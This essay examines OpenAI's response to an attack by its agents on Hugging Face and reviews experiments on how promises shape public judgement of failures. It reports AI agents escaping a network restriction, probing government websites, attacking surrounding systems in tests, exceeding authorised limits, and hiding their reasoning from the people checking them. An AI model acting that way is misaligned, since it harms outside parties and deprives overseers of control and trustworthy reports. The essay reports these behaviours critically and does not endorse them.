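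OpenAI soon relaxed its caution and restarted the large run on August 28, two days after publishing its report on the attack. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, and two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. The company limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI was now asking users to accept a less helpful product for the sake of safety, the reverse of the trade-off Altman had described in October 2025.

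OpenAI also called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date". In tests built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests disguised to get past its training, up from 59 percent. Without other safeguards, an attacker making eight independent attempts would still have about an even chance of getting one through. OpenAI does have other safeguards, but their combined protection is harder to advertise than a refusal rate.

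Less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI paused work again. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and paused the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

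On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, a quality for which OpenAI had specifically praised GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects, according to its system card. Alignment had not improved steadily from one model to the next, although "most aligned to date" might suggest that it had.

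### Proof of failure, or of rules that work

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra can be read in its favor or against it. By holding the model back, OpenAI kept a pledge about its process, since testing before release is meant to stop some releases. But it also conceded that it had trained a model that did not behave as intended, even after accelerating its alignment work in response to the Hugging Face attack.

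Those who saw the rules working could point to what OpenAI gave up by following them. Axios described August as a "script flip" because OpenAI now looked more cautious than Anthropic, which had the reputation for caution. Wijk and colleagues thought their access to transcripts set an excellent precedent for independent investigations. OpenAI also stopped a release just before its competitors would have had to respond to it, although nobody outside the company could have shown that the release was dangerous.

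Critics could reply that the rules applied to the wrong model. The framework sorts models by ability, and it slowed Astra, which had not attacked anyone. The attack came mainly from an internal model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI stopped running such models freely only after one of them had done damage. The failure was foreseeable from the Preparedness Framework's own account of the risks, so it is hard to count the August pause as a success for the framework. The shelving in September is better evidence of success, because OpenAI acted on test results before anything had gone wrong.

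Not all of the company's staff were reassured. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at the two companies had hidden how they reached their answers or given explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The sources were anonymous and the report does not describe particular tests, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the cases were. But the report makes shelving a model less reassuring, because an unreleased model can still attack from inside the company, as the internal model did in July.

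### Whether promising less is a way out

A government in Zhao's trap could in theory escape by lowering expectations, and OpenAI has tried something similar. When it revised its Model Spec on October 29, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. That admission will make it harder for critics to use the Spec as a list of broken promises, as the Wan family's lawyers did. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it had held GPT-6.1 Astra back, and it committed to training without live internet access, a promise about its own conduct rather than the model's.

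Promising less protects OpenAI only from the complaint that it broke its word. Hugging Face never relied on OpenAI's promises and had no part in the test. As with Grok, the harm was reason enough to object. Candour also weakens developers' argument that their competence is why they should be the ones to build the technology. Each admission that a model exceeded its limits makes OpenAI more believable but gives people less reason to leave the decisions with it.

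OpenAI has not scaled back all of its promises, either. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

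That commitment is much larger than a promise to refuse harmful requests. The public would also find it much harder to tell if OpenAI broke it, because OpenAI will have to meet it only at some unknown date, and people would then have to agree on what counts as control. This gives OpenAI some of the protection that Zhao thought religion gets from promising paradise. Altman conceded in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that the idea was high-level and "the details will matter a lot".

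The proposal is partly checkable because the essay suggests setting thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI has said it will publish its figures over time, although competitors could learn from them. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the numbers, because OpenAI produces them with its own code. The essay also does not say who would check that companies respect a threshold, or what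 would happen to a company that did not.

### Safety cases and the White House accord

Other people could judge whether OpenAI's models are safe instead of taking the company's word for it, and OpenAI has offered to move toward this. Its November document introduces safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each one, so that a reviewer can see which piece of evidence would bring down the argument if it failed.

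A safety case for the July test would have needed to claim that the agents could not reach the internet. OpenAI could have made that claim in good faith because it had tested its sandbox, but by late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet. A written case would have provided a place to record that observation. Someone would still have had to connect it to the claim, and the problem in July was that nobody did.

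The value of a safety case also depends on who judges it. In Britain's offshore oil industry, which adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, a regulator must accept the case before an installation can operate. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leaders have the final say on its safeguards, subject to oversight by its own board. If the same people accept the safety cases, the public will get better reasoning from the company but will still be relying on its judgment.

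The White House accord of September 29 involves outsiders more directly. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and according to press accounts it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had controls and a committee in July, so the auditor is most likely to change anything. What the auditor is allowed to examine will matter more than its independence. METR and Redwood were independent enough in August, but OpenAI had decided which week they would examine. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that companies log every incident of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. A complete log would have given an auditor a record of the May sighting.

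Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to keep it. A company that publicly claims to follow the accord but doesn't could still face a charge of deception, as Eli Lilly did, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating OpenAI. Such charges are a weak substitute for a regulator, because they come only after a company has made a false statement, and a company can largely avoid them by saying little.

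### What is left of OpenAI's authority

Before July, OpenAI based its case for trust on results, with Altman pointing to the company's track record. The attack damaged that record, and OpenAI has since relied more on its willingness to stop. This is still a claim about performance, but the company now asks people to judge it by how it handles failure.

Outsiders can check some parts of that claim much more easily than others. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and would have made it public whatever OpenAI did. The pauses, the restart of the large run and the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra are known mainly because OpenAI or its staff disclosed them, as is usual with process pledges.

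Demands have risen more because of failure than success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of every leading developer after models escaped their tests. But OpenAI's own progress also raised the standard in one way. After showing that GPT-6 Astra could stay within its limits in a test, OpenAI could hardly release a successor that did not.

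The case fits the trap most closely on the last condition, because people began to ask who should decide. After the November report on staff fears, Representative Greg Casar called for Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year. The Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked why companies should keep their power and funding if their models were too dangerous to release. In its essay, OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But it leaves developers to settle the standards among themselves, gives governments no particular role, and has not named anyone who could overrule it.

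## Experiments on whether a promise makes a failure look worse

OpenAI began to promise less after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Whether that helps depends partly on how people would have judged the same failure without the promise, which no case can show. Comparing companies does not answer this because, as with Grok, the harm differs along with the promise. An experiment can hold the harm constant by describing the same failure to two randomly chosen groups, only one of which has read the promise. If the groups' judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the promise caused the difference.

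### Satisfaction as a gap

Most of these experiments draw on expectancy disconfirmation, a theory that the marketing scholar Richard Oliver developed around 1980 to explain how customers judge products. According to the theory, people are pleased when a result beats their expectations and displeased when it falls short. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, call the theory the predominant approach to explaining citizens' satisfaction with public services.

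A simple version of the theory is

S = aE + bP + c(P − E)

where S is satisfaction, E is expectation, P is performance, and a, b and c are positive weights. The first term allows for expectations that colour a judgement directly, as when a diner enjoys a meal more because a friend praised the restaurant. The second is the effect of performance itself. The third is the gap between performance and expectation, which counts against the provider when performance falls short.

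Collecting terms gives S = (a − c)E + (b + c)P. Each extra point of expectation changes satisfaction by a − c, so a promise that raises expectations lowers satisfaction only if c is larger than a.

Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.3, performance is 4, and a promise raises expectations from 5 to 8. Satisfaction falls from 1.8 to 1.2 if c is 0.4, but rises from 2.1 to 2.4 if c is 0.1. Performance falls short of expectations in all four calculations, but when c is 0.1 the company still benefits from promising more than it delivers.

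"A promise makes a failure look worse" can mean two things. It can mean that people are less satisfied after a failure if they had heard the promise, which happens in this formula when c is larger than a. It can also mean that the failure itself lowers satisfaction more if they had heard the promise, which never happens in this formula. A two-point drop in performance lowers satisfaction by 2(b + c), or 1.4 with the first set of weights, whatever people had expected.

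A promise makes the failure itself reduce satisfaction more only if people weigh a shortfall more heavily than an equal surplus. Suppose c is 0.4 for shortfalls and 0.1 for surpluses, and performance drops from 4 to 2. Someone who expected 3 loses 1.1 points of satisfaction, and someone who expected 8 loses 1.4. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of performance depends on expectations.

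### Promises about clean streets

The political scientist Gregg Van Ryzin ran the best-known test of the theory on public services in 2013. His American participants read a press release from an invented city called Hometown. One version warned that budget cuts might leave the streets dirtier, and the other said the city would keep them as clean as people expected. Participants then saw a photograph of a street that was either almost clean or slightly littered. The optimistic release raised average expectations from 3.75 to 4.61 on a seven-point scale. The cleaner street made people more satisfied, but the release had no detectable effect on satisfaction, and there was no interaction between the release and the street's cleanliness.

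Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017), in *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model*, repeated the experiment three times with American online workers. The first time, they used Van Ryzin's texts with similar photographs. The second time, they made both the promises and the streets more extreme. The third time, they showed participants the street before a statement that the city had supposedly issued two months earlier. The percentages below are the share of the variation in satisfaction that each factor explains, leaving aside what the others explain.

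| Version | Participants | Cleanliness of the street | City's statement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 309 | 11.6% | 1.4% | none detected |
| Extreme promises and streets | 173 | 68.2% | 4.7% | none detected |
| Street shown first | 165 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 2.7% |

In all three versions the optimistic statement made people more satisfied, and the effect was largest when they read it after seeing the street. Participants who had seen the cleaner street rated their satisfaction at 5.71 after the optimistic statement and 3.83 after the pessimistic one. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu suspect that people used the statement as an anchor to reinterpret what they had already seen. They advise officials who want satisfied citizens against deliberately lowering expectations, which is roughly what OpenAI has been trying to do.

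They also concluded that they had found no disconfirmation, because the interaction they expected from it did not appear. That conclusion is too strong, because the formula above gives no interaction when people compare performance with expectations but weigh shortfalls and surpluses equally. The results do suggest that a was at least as large as c, so any disappointment did not outweigh the benefit of an optimistic statement.

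The replications are weaker evidence against an extra penalty for shortfalls. With four groups, the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real interaction of d standard deviations requires about 31/d² people per group. The first replication had about 77 per group, so it could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, which is large for this kind of research. The second had fewer people but much stronger materials, and still showed no sign of an interaction. A littered street is also a mild failure, and few people would call a mayor a liar because of it.

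Other replications mostly agree with Van Ryzin's. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory"*, supported his findings in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and thought the model promising in various settings. Danish researchers who asked about schools and libraries also supported his findings, though they found that higher expectations raised satisfaction as well. In *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction*, Favero, Walker and Zhang (2025) followed 654 Hong Kong residents over four survey rounds and found their satisfaction relatively stable. If attitudes to AI developers are as stable, a single broken promise may not change them much.

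The evidence that high expectations make people less satisfied is either weak or hard to interpret. Oliver James's 2011 experiments found that people with very high expectations tended to be slightly less satisfied. Surveys find larger effects of the gap between expectations and performance than experiments do. Van Ryzin's own survey of New Yorkers, *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004), gave the gap a fundamental role in satisfaction. But satisfied people may say afterwards that a service beat their expectations, in which case satisfaction produces the reported gap. Even that survey led Van Ryzin to suggest that city managers should encourage high expectations.

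### Hypocrisy and good reputations

A city that fails to clean a street disappoints people, but a company that breaks its own stated principles may also look dishonest. The marketing scholars Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz tested this in a 2009 article on corporate hypocrisy. Participants read about a company's stated standards of social responsibility and about conduct that contradicted them. They thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. The contradiction raised perceived hypocrisy in both orders, so a statement could do a company more harm than good.

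Two further experiments tested ways to reduce the damage. The damage depended partly on how abstractly the company worded its statement. It was also reduced by what the researchers called inoculation, a message that prepares people in advance for evidence against the company. Inoculation worked whether the company's statement came before or after that evidence. Developers' hedges in system cards are a kind of inoculation, but they can't work on users who never read them.

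This experiment and the reversed street experiment both suggest that a promise damages a company most when people know about it before the failure. Most people who heard about the attack on Hugging Face had probably never read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If they learned of its promises at all, they did so from reports of the failure. Neither experiment quite matches this situation, because a critic who quotes an old promise uses it to accuse the company, whereas the participants simply read what the city or the company had said.

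Evidence from real markets is mixed. In a 2006 article on the "liability of good reputation", Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations lost more market share after a recall than those with worse ones. Reputations weren't assigned at random, so part of the difference may have another cause, such as the press paying more attention when an admired company has a recall.

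Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen found the opposite in 2009, when they studied share prices after 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies. Companies with a record of helping society at large lost less value, but a record of treating customers and suppliers well gave no such protection.

These two findings are compatible if a good reputation generally protects a company but makes failures more damaging when they involve the quality it is known for. For example, a carmaker known for reliability loses more when its cars are unreliable. If so, Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose might make people more patient with it after an unrelated mistake, but its reputation for safety would make a safety failure more damaging. This is a guess based on studies of other industries. The two studies also measure different things, since investors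 may forgive a company that its customers are leaving.

### What happens when companies oversell AI

Claims about AI change what people expect. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), participants learned about the same driving system under one of two invented names, "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist", and then drove with it. According to the driver-training company eDriving, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group thought the system could act to avoid a vehicle steering into the car from the side, compared with 4 percent of the DriveAssist group. After the drive, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group.

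Whether the raised expectations last is less clear. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. For some rounds, the researchers falsely told them that AI was correcting the cursor or adjusting it to their pulse and sweat. Students expected to do better with the AI, but they did no better, and afterwards they rated the workload and usability about the same as without it. The study was too small to detect small differences. The students also learned of the deception only at the end, so the study did not test how people judge a promise they know to be false.

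*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on language models. Each of 162 Americans worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message for a job application and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, they read a page that either described the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

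On a seven-point scale of intelligence, people who had read an inflated description of their model rated it 5.46 before using it, and people who had read a deflated one rated theirs 4.79. After the tasks, the first group's ratings fell and the second group's rose, but the gap did not fully close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, not on how it was described.

Overselling therefore produced more disappointment but still left people with a better opinion. A company would conclude that it should promise less if it counted disappointed users, but more if it looked only at ratings. Morabito and colleagues also found that people's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, not how good their work was. That looks like disconfirmation, but participants supplied both ratings themselves, and a pleasant session could have raised both.

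None of this involved a serious failure. De Freitas (2025) comes closer in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, a Harvard Business Review article for managers, which reports that people blame a company more for an AI failure if it had overstated what its AI could do. These claims are about ability, but for a self-driving car that is nearly the same as safety, because saying a car can drive itself implies that it will not hit anyone. This is the best support in AI research for the idea that a broken promise adds to the blame.

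People do not punish every exaggeration, however. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested how 401 people responded to false claims about how much AI a company uses. Participants judged a company harshly when it denied using AI that it did use, but there was no comparable effect when it claimed to use AI that it did not. Perhaps people already discount boasts in advertising, as the law on puffery does. A boast can also hurt a company that has not failed. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* reports that claims of AI's superiority can make consumers see AI as a threat and think less of the brand.

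Developers may find it difficult to lower users' expectations. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated advice that came with various disclaimers. Their trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings and stayed high whichever disclaimer they saw. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may therefore have little effect on what users expect.

### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Older research looks at how people react after watching a machine fail, whether or not anyone had promised anything. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and had to bet on either a statistical model or a person. Those who first watched the model make mistakes became less confident in it and less willing to bet on it, even when they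 had also seen it beat the human forecaster. People seemed to forgive the same mistakes more easily in a person.

Later work has set limits on that finding. If it held for chatbots without those limits, developers would be in trouble even if they promised nothing, since every model makes mistakes. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because their participants had mostly not seen the algorithm err. In 2021 Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers until they saw them make errors. The difference that then appeared went away when the algorithm showed that it could learn. OpenAI often presents safety as continual learning, which may therefore help it with users, as long as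 they can see the improvement.

People may also lose confidence in an algorithm without turning against the company behind it. *When Algorithms Fail*, a set of experiments in the Journal of Marketing, found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible. Dietvorst and his colleagues found people more forgiving of humans than of algorithms, but their participants were choosing whom to bet on, not judging a brand.

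In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as one in which an AI system destroyed somebody's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the system and the system itself. A third of them gave the system some of the blame. When the researchers told them that a machine cannot legally bear fault, much of its share moved to the victim and the user. Blaming an AI system can therefore shield victims and users as well as its developer, and the system's failure may not automatically count against the developer.

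### Satisfaction, trust and the right to decide

None of these studies measured legitimacy. Van Ryzin asked people how satisfied they would be with the city government's performance. Wagner and his colleagues measured perceived hypocrisy and attitudes to the company, Rhee and Haunschild used market share, and Dietvorst and his colleagues recorded which forecaster people chose. A resident of Hometown could give the city the lowest satisfaction score and still think it should be responsible for cleaning the streets.

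People's trust in chatbots can change separately from their confidence in particular answers. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people used chatbots with a tool that warned them about risks during use. Afterwards they thought the chatbots' answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not show a matching change. The researchers caution that the tool may not have caused all of the difference. If warnings about errors do not lower trust in chatbots, it would be hard to infer from either measure what people think about who should control them.

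A second paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, from 2018, comes closer to that question than most. People were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points, although this did not make the model more accurate. Better performance might not have made them as willing. The effect of having a small say in the outcome resembles the protection that Zhao thinks procedures give.

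After a real failure, people can be dissatisfied with an institution and still accept its right to decide. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, treats lost legitimacy as one of several kinds of damage that outlast a failed AI system. His example is an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later, the prime minister's party won the general election, and he stayed in office. Voters could be appalled by what the state had done and still use an accepted procedure to choose who should run it.

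### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary what an AI developer says about safety and then show people a failure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups earlier experiments on AI errors by the cue participants received, such as a sign of uncertainty, a description of where the system tends to fail or a general disclaimer. These cues all give information about an answer or a system, whereas a promise comes from the developer, who can break it.

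*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) provides half of a suitable design. It used 24 scenarios and randomly showed each participant either a use of AI alone or the same use with a failure. Also varying whether participants see a promise would produce four groups: promise and failure, promise only, failure only, and neither. The groups that see no failure are necessary because the research on "better than human" claims suggests that a promise can change opinions by itself. The developer should be fictional so that participants' existing opinions of Musk or Altman don't affect their answers.

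After reading, participants would rate their satisfaction and trust, then answer a separate question about whether the company should keep the power to set its model's rules or whether a regulator, court or legislature should take it over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for the company falls from 60 to 50 percent after a failure without a promise, and from 70 to 45 percent after a failure with one. The drop is 15 points larger with the promise, and support after the failure is 5 points lower than it would have been without one.

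The experiment would have to be much larger than the street studies. By the same rule as before, detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 785 people per group, or about 3,100 in all. Each added variation would need more people, but several would be worth the money. Researchers could compare an outcome claim with a process pledge, and could have some participants read the promise before the failure and others after it. They should also include at least one plainly harmful failure, such as sexual images of a real person, and one that people disagree about, such as a set of pictures of chief executives. The Grok case suggests that the promise would matter more for the disputed failure. Some participants could first read about a developer that had kept its promises for a year, to test Zhao's claim that success raises demands.

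Even a well-run version would have a weakness, because a person who reads about an invented company has lost nothing. A developer could run a more realistic test by randomly showing its new users one of two accurate safety statements, one confident and one cautious, and comparing how each group reacts to the failures that will happen anyway. It would have to publish the result, which might be unwelcome either way. The test could show that promising less doesn't protect the company, or that its own marketing makes users angrier when its product fails.
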